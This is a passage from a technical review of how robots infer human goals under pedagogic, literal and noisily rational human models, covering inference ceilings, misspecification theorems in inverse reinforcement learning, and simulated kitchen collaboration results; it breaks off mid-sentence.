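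In one test, 90% of the simulated people used the first strategy, but the robot initially gave the two strategies equal weight. A robot that kept those weights made more errors than one that assumed everybody used the first strategy. A robot that updated the weights for each person overcame the wrong starting point and approached the performance of a robot that knew each person's strategy. The set-up made this easier, because people never changed strategy and always used one of the two that the robot considered. Updating also took several rounds with the same person, which aren't available to a robot that has to act after a single move.

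### The inference ceiling

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied with an argument against the literal robot. They do not dispute the theorem, but they argue that a literal robot can start from an ordinary belief and become impossible to correct in time, however well the person chooses.

The example is again the block game, where the target is either an L (one new block on top and one at the side) or a wider shape (both at the side). Each correct placement adds 1 to the pair's score and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

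A literal person who wants the wide shape always starts at the side. One who wants the L starts there half the time, because the top is just as good to her. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely to come from someone building the wide shape. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, its belief after seeing that block is

2b / (1 + b).

At b = 0.2, this is 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a limit an inference ceiling. In general, if the true goal has k equally good first moves, the only other goal has m, and the person makes a move that suits both, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). The 60% belief in a sandwich after the person reached for bread in the kitchen is also an inference ceiling, with k = 2, m = 3 and b = 1/2.

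A higher β does not raise the ceiling, because the formula above already assumes that the person makes no errors. Raising β makes her less likely to choose a worse move over a better one, but the two first moves for the L are equally good, so even an error-free literal person chooses between them at random.

The ceiling matters when it is too low for the robot to change what it does. Here, after the person places a block at the side, the robot adds its own block at the side only if it is more than 50% sure that she wants the wide shape, which requires b to be above 1/3. At b = 0.2, the robot responds to a block at the side by adding one on top, and to a block on top by adding one at the side. Both sequences produce an L, so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it with either move.

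The limit applies to a single action. If she could build the same shape several times with the same robot, each first block at the side would double the odds on the wide shape, and the robot's belief in it would rise from 20% to 33%, 50% and then 67%. The literal robot would eventually favor the wide shape, after one or two spoiled shapes.

A robot can also guide the person into more informative situations. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that steers the person towards states where different goals call for different next moves. In those states, her move reveals what she wants even if she isn't teaching. They found that the robot inferred goals earlier and more accurately with this planner than with baseline strategies. The planner would not help in the block game, because the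 robot's only earlier choice is where to put the second block and, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the alternative position leads to a problem with the same structure.

### One round of reasoning about teaching

The pragmatic robot exceeds the ceiling by assuming that the person considers how a literal robot would respond. This does not work if she imagines a literal robot that always takes its best action. At b = 0.2, that robot completes an L whatever she does. Someone who wants the wide shape then earns 0 from either move, and someone who wants the L earns 2 from either, so neither has a reason to signal which shape she wants.

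Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have her imagine a literal robot that makes errors. It chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a rationality parameter of its own, β_R. A block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 20% to 33%, which is too little to change its best action but enough to change the probabilities. At β_R = 1, it adds its own block at the side 34% of the time after she has used the side, and 88% of the time after she has used the top. From the paper's payoffs, she can then expect:

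| She wants | Side first | Top first |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best first move. A pedagogic human who makes no errors always starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the L. The pragmatic robot expects this, so it becomes certain of her goal after one move and takes the action that completes it. Only the literal robot she imagines makes errors, which serve to break the tie between her moves. The real robot always takes the action it believes is best.

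The same signals emerge for every b strictly between 0 and 1, so she doesn't need to know how confident the robot is at the start. She must still reason about the robot in this way, or behave as if she did.

The general method repeats this calculation for each goal. It then checks the two conditions of the optimality proof, that each goal has a separate signal and that signalling does not reduce the reward. If either fails, it reports that the game does not qualify. The running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, and is far shorter than the time needed to plan over every belief the robot might hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to later work games in which one action suits several goals and so only narrows them down.

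### What each pair earns

The block game is simple enough to compare the four pairs directly. The following averages are a calculation from the paper's payoffs, for players who make no errors and a robot that starts with b = 0.2:

| Human | Robot | Wide shape wanted (20%) | L wanted (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| pedagogic | literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
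| literal | literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| literal | pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The order agrees with the ranking theorem. The second and third pairs tie because no signal can change the literal robot's response. In the last pair, a literal person who wants an L starts at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot interprets a side start as a request for the wide shape and adds a second block there. One block is then right and the other wrong, so the pair earns 0.

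Here G and L are both 0.4, so the break-even p is 1/2, and the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half the people it works with are teaching. For other values of b below 1/3, the break-even p is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), which is 78% at b = 0.1 and 14% at b = 0.3. When b is above 1/3, the literal robot also responds to a side move with a side move, so the two robots behave identically. The choice between them matters only when the person may want something the robot considers unlikely. The less likely the robot considers it, the surer it should be that she is teaching before it interprets her moves pragmatically.

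Lazarski and Fernández Fisac put more weight on corrigibility, by which they mean that the person's next action can correct the robot. (In AI safety the word more often describes a system that lets people change it or shut it down.) The pragmatic robot is corrigible because, for each goal, the person has a move that achieves it, whatever the robot believed at first. The two argue that this responsiveness is worth having even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate.

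The table supports this for people who want the wide shape. They get it from the pragmatic robot, even if they are literal, and never from the literal robot. Literal people who want the L are worse off with the pragmatic robot, because they get the L half the time instead of always. Being able to correct the robot is of limited use to them, since they don't know that it treats their first block as a signal.

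The worst-case argument for the literal robot also depends on averaging over goals. On that average, the literal robot never earns less than 1.6, while the pragmatic robot can earn as little as 1.2. But for the person whose goal is served worst, the literal robot earns 0 and the pragmatic robot earns 1 on average. A designer would therefore choose the literal robot to guard against a wrong model of the person, but the pragmatic robot to protect a person with an unexpected goal.

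### When the teacher makes errors

These payoffs hold only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose she always intends to teach but makes the wrong move with probability ε, and the pragmatic robot treats every move as a certain signal. Each mistake reduces the payoff from 2 to 0, so the pair earns 2(1 − ε) on average. The literal robot completes an L regardless and still averages 1.6. The pragmatic robot therefore earns less than the literal one if she makes mistakes more than 20% of the time, even though it is right that she is teaching.

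A noisily rational teacher slips more often when her moves have similar values, and this depends on the β_R of the literal robot she imagines. With β_R = 1 and b = 0.2, a block at the side leaves the pragmatic robot 31% sure of the wide shape if her β is 1, which is no better than the literal robot's ceiling. The figure rises to 71% at β = 5 and 95% at β = 10. It passes 50%, where the robot's response changes, at a β of about 2.7. (These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas. As in the paper, the imagined robot assumes an error-free human.)

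The required β rises steeply if the imagined robot is more reliable. When β_R is 10, that robot will almost certainly complete an L whatever she does. Her two moves then differ in value by only about 0.003, and her β would have to reach about 545 before the pragmatic robot changed its response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that for b below 1/3 the difference in value shrinks exponentially as β_R grows. If β_R is close to 0, the imagined robot acts almost at random, and someone who wants the L has little reason to avoid the side. Their result that the pragmatic robot becomes certain holds for any positive β_R, but only in the limit where the human makes no errors.

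The analysis also leaves out badly suboptimal moves, such as placing a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such moves are extremely unlikely under every goal, and that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to keep the example small, but a robot working with people would have to handle some of these errors. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by computing the robot's beliefs for a range of priors and values of β, without human participants, so they did not test whether enough people teach in this way, or do so reliably enough.

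### Better predictions can mean worse inferences

A designer may not be able to settle the matter by recording what people do and choosing the human model that predicts it best. In Milli and Dragan's reanalysis of human teaching data, the pedagogic model was better than the literal model at predicting the actions of people who were trying to teach, but the robot that used it inferred their goals no more accurately.

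They constructed a small example to show how this can happen. There are two goals, three possible actions (x, y and z) and nine observations. Two models give the probability of each action under each goal:

| Goal | Observed x, y, z | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to all the observed actions, given the goals. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for the first model and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for the second, so the first gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does.

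The inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model gives to all the true goals after seeing the actions. The robot starts with both goals equally likely. Under either model, x can come only from goal 1 and z only from goal 2, so only the three observations of y matter. The first model treats y as equally likely under both goals and gives each true goal a probability of 1/2, for a total of (1/2)³ = 1/8. The second gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3. Goal 1 was the true goal once and goal 2 twice, so the total is

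1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first model.

The second model therefore predicts worse but infers better. This result depends on correcting the second total, which the paper prints as (1/3)(2/3)³, or about 0.099. The exponent should be 2. With an exponent of 3, the second model would be worse on both measures.

The example relies on a mismatched prior. Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, but the robot starts by treating both goals as equally likely. The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly, while the second happens to compensate for the bad prior. If the robot started with probabilities of 1/3 for goal 1 and 2/3 for goal 2, the first model would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and the second 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would also be better at inference.

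The problem can remain even with a correct prior, as the task with two tools shows. The person picks the correct tool 73.1% of the time, and suppose she always uses her left hand. One model has the correct β of 1 but gives each hand a probability of 1/2. Another correctly predicts the hand but assumes β = 3. The second model predicts her behaviour better, giving it a geometric mean probability of 0.43 per pick over many picks, compared with 0.28 for the first. But she uses the same hand for both jobs, so it is no evidence of which one she wants. If the robot judges each pick separately, the first model is better at inferring her true job, giving it a geometric mean probability of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the second, whose high β makes it overconfident.

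Inference by Bayes' rule depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. A model can predict actions more accurately by capturing details that do not vary with the goal, and still get that comparison wrong. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly to inferential likelihood, but note that this is harder to compute because every evaluation involves a sum over all possible goals. It also requires examples in which the designer knows what the person wanted. Their example proves only that better prediction can accompany worse inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those assumptions, a sufficiently accurate model guarantees an accurate inference.

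## Theory: how far a wrong model of human error can mislead

A robot sees only a person's behaviour, which depends on both what she wants and how she errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour is not enough to work out both, so more data may not fix a wrong model of human error.

### One behaviour, many explanations

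Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. An explanation of her behaviour pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces what she does.

Take the task with two tools again, and suppose that she picks tool A every time. At least three explanations fit:

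| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| job A | she always picks the best tool for the job |
| job B | she always picks the worst tool for the job |
| either job | she takes the nearest tool, which is A |

The robot could test for the habit by moving the tools, but no test can separate the other two explanations, because the worst choice for one goal is always the best choice for its opposite. The same problem arises in any task. Reversing the sign of every reward and assuming a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every situation. Ordinary ambiguity in IRL is milder, since a robot can reduce it by watching an error-free person in many different environments.

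A robot that predicts her perfectly can therefore still do serious harm. For any plan and any reward function R, the plan's loss if R is the true reward and its loss if −R is the true reward add up to the gap between the best and worst plans under R, so at least one of these losses must be half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. The bound assumes that every reward function is possible, including those under which doing nothing is disastrous. In the two-tool task, however, waiting always earns 0, so a cautious robot can limit its loss to 1, when the worst possible loss is 4.

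The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they argue that this does not help:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the behaviour with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
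2. Given the behaviour, a few more instructions produce an empty explanation, such as "she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and she maximises reward". This is about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation also has to record how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need a great many details like this.

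The third step is a conjecture, and program lengths depend on the programming language. The problem of reversed signs is harder to avoid. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity gives the robot no reason to prefer what the person wants to the exact opposite. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but the choice matters for a robot because it has to act on the goal it infers.

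The robot needs an assumption that does not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they reason that people must share some of them because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The Boltzmann model makes one by using a positive β, which rules out the person who prefers the worst tool. Robots that estimate a person's biases from data also rely on such assumptions.

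### β and the size of a reward

A positive β settles the sign of the reward but not its size. In the Boltzmann formula β only ever appears multiplied by Q, so a long record of choices between A and B reveals only the product:

β × (value of A − value of B) = ln(how often she picks A / how often she picks B)

Someone who picks the better tool 73.1% of the time may be careless (β = 1) and value it 1 unit more than the other, or careful (β = 5) and value it only 0.2 units more.

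Often this makes no difference. Multiplying every reward by 5 doesn't change their order, so a robot that only has to find the best action will find the same one. A wrong β did mislead the overconfident robot in the earlier two-tool example, because the tools' values were fixed at 1 and 0. The robot couldn't rescale them to absorb the error in β, so the error distorted its belief about the job.

The scale also matters when the robot compares her rewards with a penalty in fixed units, such as a penalty for interrupting her. Suppose it knows from many finished jobs that she picks the right tool 73.1% of the time. This rate fits a β of 1 with a difference in value of 1 between the tools, and it fits a β of 5 with a difference of 0.2 equally well. She now picks A, and the robot can either start job A at once or ask her first, at a penalty of 0.1. If starting the wrong job loses the difference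 in value between the tools, then starting at once loses 0.269 on average when β is 1, so the robot should ask. When β is 5, starting at once loses 0.054 on average, so the robot should start.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analysed a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a person. They proved that the robot always remains under the person's supervision if she is fully rational. If she makes errors, it remains under her supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what she wants. They also pointed out that a person who has to choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently on different days, which looks like error to the robot. If she chooses each option half the time, she may value them equally, be careless, or have no way of ranking them.

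Combining two kinds of feedback is riskier still, because a wrong β can then reverse a ranking. Suppose the robot compares tools A and B by watching which one a person reaches for, and tools C and B by asking her questions. She favours A over B 73.1% of the time, and C over B equally often. If β is 1 for her reaching and 5 for her answers, A is worth 1 more to her than B, and C only 0.2 more, so A is the best tool. If the two values are swapped, C is the best. A robot that assumed the same β for both would rate A and C equally. It could find out which she prefers by also asking her about A and B, which would reveal the ratio between the two βs.

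### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of a systematic bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the robot has to infer how much finishing is worth to her. Since delay slightly lowers the reward, an error-free person would do the task on the first day or never.

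One robot models Alice as optimal apart from random noise of unknown size. After watching her relax for six days, it is very confident that finishing the task is worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does the task, the robot attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. Another robot considers that she may discount hyperbolically, giving especially heavy weight to immediate effort, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

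An error like this may go unnoticed when a model predicts well. In another of their examples, a person does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time.

Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the human model can ever guarantee a small error in the reward. In their setting θ consists of one or more continuous numbers, and the robot picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's true choice probabilities P and the assumed ones P̃:

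KL = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / P̃(a))

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions agree, and grows as the person more often takes actions that are unlikely under the model. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

Their instability theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the human and any set of observed actions. However small a divergence from the model is allowed, there is a possible human who stays within it in every state and for every reward, yet for whom the robot's squared error in θ exceeds half its largest possible value. This error does not depend on the robot seeing unusual behavior, because each observed action is the one she is most likely to take under her true reward.

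The proof constructs this human to fit the data. It starts from the assumed model and chooses a θ far from the one the robot will infer. For that θ only, it raises the probability density in a tiny interval around each observed action. The intervals are so narrow that she rarely acts inside them, and her overall behaviour hardly changes. But all the observed actions lie inside them, so a robot with the correct model would have inferred the distant θ.

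Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1. Her reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), which favours high numbers when θ is near 1 and low numbers when θ is near 0. The robot sees a single high number and infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ below 0.001 choose numbers in a tiny interval around the observed one with a billion times the density that the robot's model predicts. If the observed number is 0.99 and the interval is a trillionth wide, the paper's formulas give a divergence of only about 0.01 between the model and people's actual choices.

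They also imply that she would land in the sliver only about once in 1,700 choices, so the observation that misleads the robot is rare even though it is the most likely single point. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely to arise in practice. It also needs continuous actions, because with only a few possible actions, making the observed ones much more probable would noticeably change her behaviour.

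### When a better model guarantees a better inference

Under a further assumption, Hong and colleagues proved a stability theorem:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here θ̃ is what the robot infers, and θ* is what it would infer from the same data with the true human model. The divergence is averaged over the states the person visits and covers only her behaviour under her true reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

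The constant c comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity. As a function of θ, the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so it can't have two separate peaks. With unlimited data, the bound follows in two steps. First, the average log-likelihood under the assumed model is highest at θ̃, so at θ* it is lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Second, this gap can't exceed the divergence, because no θ can fit her behaviour better than her own choice probabilities do.

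Suppose a person is choosing between tools A and B, and let θ be how much more A is worth to her than B. The robot knows that θ is between 0 and 2. The true value is 1 and her β is 0.5, but the robot assumes a β of 1. She picks A 62.2% of the time, so the robot infers that θ is 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The divergence is 0.028 and c is 0.105, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.53.

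Log-concavity fails if an action is attractive at both ends of the range of θ but not in the middle. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. A person would behave this way if going up led to two prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, and another direction led to one worth 6. When she goes up, the robot has two separate explanations for her choice, and a slight error in its model can make it switch from one to the other.

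They also worked out how much divergence particular biases can cause. If the robot assumes a discount factor of γ̃ and a short-sighted person uses γ*, the average divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The bound goes to zero as the bias does, but the constants can be enormous. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it permits a divergence of 500. Compare that with the divergence between a person who always makes the same choice out of five and a model that chooses at random, which is 1.6. Their bound for a person with false beliefs about the effects of her actions has a similar form and grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

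The formulas guarantee little at realistic values, so much depends on the experiments that Hong and colleagues reported in 2022. The simplest used 8-by-4 grids. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3, at the risk of falling into lava, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The robot inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming that the person was noisily rational and had correct beliefs. In fact, she either underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted. In all three layouts, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

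The same result held in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer which of 32 possible positions the pad was in, from 10,000 observations at a time. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They built the robot's model of the human by mixing this program with a near-optimal pilot in varying proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation program's share of the mix grew.

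These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy for the robot. It had to infer only one number each time, and in the last experiment its model of the human moved straight towards the correct one. Researchers who improve a human model are more likely to correct one bias and leave others in place, and the experiment does not test whether each such correction helps.

### What each human model tolerates

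Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between the assumed model and actual human behavior still allow a sound inference of the reward. They assume unlimited data and use two tests of soundness. The stricter test requires the inferred reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that the same policies rank highest.

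They applied these tests to three models. The optimal model assumes that the human makes no errors. The familiar Boltzmann model computes the value of each action as if she will choose perfectly from then on. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that she maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping her choices random, so she allows for her own future randomness when she plans.

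| The robot's model | It orders all policies correctly if | It finds the best policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | never guaranteed | the model is exactly right, and she uses every optimal action |
| Boltzmann | she is Boltzmann-rational, with any β | she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | she fits the model, with any α | no simple condition known |

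The optimal model thus tolerates no error, while the Boltzmann model tolerates a good deal if the robot only needs the best policy. Suppose three tools are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a person, and she picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. No value of β makes the Boltzmann model produce those percentages. A robot using the model still correctly concludes that the first tool is best, but it ranks the third tool above the second because she picks it more often. If the first tool breaks, the robot will therefore hand her the worst one. And if habit or short-sightedness makes a wrong choice her most common one, the robot gets even the best policy wrong.

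A robot's mistakes about a human's options can be as harmful as mistakes about her reasoning. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if the robot wrongly believes she can take an action, it may conclude that she strongly wants to avoid it. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Freedman and colleagues found such errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

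None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, even under the looser test, because the robot cannot tell from the human's behaviour whether her true reward contains certain extra terms. These terms come from assigning each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to her reward whenever she moves from s to s′. In the discounted total along any path, they cancel except for a term for the starting state, which is the same for every plan, so her behaviour does not change.

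The robot doesn't need to know the potential Φ as long as its discount factor γ is right. But if the true discount factor is 0.98 and the robot assumes 0.99, the potential terms in its inferred reward no longer cancel, leaving a spurious bonus of 0.01 × Φ(s′) for entering s′. The observations don't limit the size of Φ, so the bonus can be large. A potential of 1,000 produces a bonus of 10, far more than real rewards of around 1.

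A wrong model of how the world responds to the human's actions misleads the robot in the same way. Suppose that lifting a full pan causes a spill 10% of the time, but the robot believes the rate is 11%. In the robot's model, a fictitious penalty of 890 for spilling and a fictitious bonus of 110 for not spilling average out to zero, so the robot can't rule them out from her choices. At the true rate, they add an average of 10 to the value of lifting the pan.

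*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This points against Skalse and Abate's 2022 presumption that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to nearly correct recommendations. The 2024 paper replaces the pass-or-fail tests with a distance between reward functions called STARC. STARC first removes differences that do not affect the order of policies, such as scale and potentials. The distance is 0 for two rewards that order all policies identically and reaches 1 for a reward and its exact opposite.

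### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The stability theorem implies that a slightly wrong discount factor is nearly harmless, while Skalse and Abate prove that no error in it is safe. Both results hold because they assume that the robot chooses from different sets of rewards.

Skalse and Abate let the reward for every transition vary freely. Adding potentials then changes θ without changing any choice probability. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so no positive c exists and the stability theorem does not apply. Hong and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that exactly one θ fits the data best under the true human model. In their grids, only the value of the goal is unknown, so potentials cannot be added. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may disappear when the robot considers a restricted set of rewards. For example, if only one transition carries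 reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

The two pairs of results also use different measures of error. In the example with the wrong β, the squared error was 0.25 even though the robot correctly preferred tool A. Squared distance can also be small when the error matters, because two rewards that are both close to zero can lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using this distance, for assuming a unique best fit, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues list all three as limitations.

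When designing a robot, the choice of which rewards it may consider is therefore as important as the choice of human model. A small mistake about a person's foresight may be enough to mislead a robot that learns a separate reward for every situation, because many different rewards could explain her choices. There are fewer possible explanations if the robot only has to infer how much she values one goal. However, a restricted set of rewards may not include what she actually wants.

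### A person who is still learning

So far, the person has known what she wants from the start, but people often have to find out. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a robot can infer from such a person when it sees her choices but not the rewards she receives.

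The first result assumes only that the human is a no-regret learner, which means that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The robot can then find her best option by predicting that whatever she chose last is what she likes most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these predictions loses at most 1 more in total than she loses while learning. In a task with several states, the robot remembers her last choice in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

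The robot can't count on learning anything more about a person's preferences. Suppose she chooses thrillers every night. She has no regret if thrillers are the only films she enjoys, and none if she enjoys all films equally. No method can tell these cases apart from her choices, so in at least one of them the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks. If the service runs out of thrillers, the robot has no basis for choosing what to offer instead.

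A learner who keeps making errors reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and whose estimates gradually approach the truth. The robot records the share p(a) of past choices that went to each option and estimates

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options) + a constant.

If a person's errors add up to about √T over T choices, the robot's add up to about √(T log T), so the robot's average error per choice approaches zero as T grows. The robot learns how much she likes every option because she keeps choosing the ones she likes less at rates that reflect their value. In simulations, some systematic biases have also made behaviour more informative.

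The guarantee holds only after she has tried every option, and it weakens if she picks some of them very rarely. It also requires the robot to know β, because assuming twice the true value halves every estimated difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the robot can also match her choice probabilities with a similarly small total error, but this is still an open question.

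## Simulations of shared tasks with imperfect human players

The proofs so far bound the error in the reward a robot infers. But the person cares whether the shared task succeeds, which also depends on how the robot acts on its inference and how much the person's own mistakes harm the task. Simulations can measure task success directly. Because the researcher programs both the human player and the robot, the player's errors can be varied separately from the robot's assumptions about them.

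### Four humans and four robots in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2018 on the kitchen task, with three ingredients and four recipes, and computed the policies with their modified Bellman update. They simulated four humans, two pedagogic and two literal, with one of each type acting under Boltzmann noise and the other without it. Each of the four robots planned for one of these humans. The table gives the share of runs in which each human-robot pair made the right meal.

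| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects noise | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic, error-free | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.94 |
| pedagogic, noisy | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.91 |
| literal, error-free | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| literal, noisy | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.41 |
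| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

The human's behavior affects success far more than the robot's assumptions do. Average success falls from 94% with the best human to 41% with the worst, but only from 77% with the best robot to 66% with the worst.

Noise lowers performance by an average of 2.5 percentage points with the pedagogic human and 29 with the literal human. Part of that difference may arise because the same β can produce different error rates in the two humans. Both choose actions using the Boltzmann formula, but only the pedagogic human accounts for the robot's response when she values her actions. There are also some errors that no robot could correct. The recipes specify exact quantities, so an unwanted tomato presumably spoils a sandwich no matter what the robot has inferred.

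With the noisy literal human, the robot with the correct model does best, at 48.4% compared with 35.7% to 40.9% for the others. It does worst with each of the other three humans. It fails about a quarter of the time with the pedagogic humans, while the other robots almost always succeed with them. A likely reason is that it mistakes clear signals for errors. If the meal is worth 1 and β is 1, a noisy sandwich-maker reaches for tomatoes at least 37% as often as she reaches for bread, even though tomatoes ruin her meal. A robot that expects this behaviour can't infer much about a human's goal from seeing her reach for tomatoes.

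The literal robot that expects no errors does as well on average as the two pragmatic ones. It rules out every recipe that the chosen ingredient doesn't suit, which is what a teacher wants when she picks an ingredient that gives away the recipe. This works only if the task offers choices that reveal the goal, and the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has none for the wide shape.

The results for the noisy players follow Milli and Dragan's ranking: 0.969 for the pedagogic human with the pragmatic robot, 0.752 for the pedagogic human with the literal robot, 0.484 for the literal human with the literal robot, and 0.409 for the literal human with the pragmatic robot. For the error-free players the last two places are reversed, with the literal human scoring 0.743 with the pragmatic robot and 0.698 with the literal one. The literal robot should be the literal human's best partner, so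 the reversal probably reflects chance or approximations in the planning. Malik and colleagues report a spread of about 0.46 for both of these error-free averages, but it measures the variation between single runs, which either succeed or fail, and not the precision of the averages.

In a separate comparison with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the jointly optimal pair always made the right meal, while the error-free literal pair failed up to half the time.

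### Slips and a habit of waiting

A follow-up experiment in the same kitchen used ten versions of the simulated human's choice rule, each in a pedagogic and a literal form. The human either made no errors, was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1 or 5, or took a random action 1% or 10% of the time. Each of these five rules was used with and without a bias towards waiting. Malik and colleagues again found that pairs succeeded much more often when the human was pedagogic, and that the human's errors then did less harm. The versions with a fixed rate of random actions partly address the objection that equal β need not mean equal error rates.

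Malik and colleagues created the bias by giving the human a private reward of 0.25 every time she waited, which is large next to the 1 she earns for a whole meal. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, her behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether this is a bias or a preference. Malik and colleagues treated it as a bias by scoring only the meal.

Waiting is also a fairly mild habit to test. It can make a code in which waiting means "sandwich" unreliable, but it never adds a wrong ingredient. The experiment did not include a habit of reaching for the nearest ingredient, which would both make the code unreliable and add wrong ingredients.

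### How much noise the robot should expect

An earlier experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, from 2016, suggests that a robot should expect some errors from a person who teaches, although the kitchen results might suggest otherwise. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time while the robot observes. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of its closeness to 3 or 10 landmarks. The robot is given the landmarks' locations but has to learn the weights, which can be positive or negative.

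The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL. It looks for weights under which a noisily rational person would, on average, pass as close to each landmark as this person did. An expert who ignores the robot goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The teacher instead chooses the path τ that maximises

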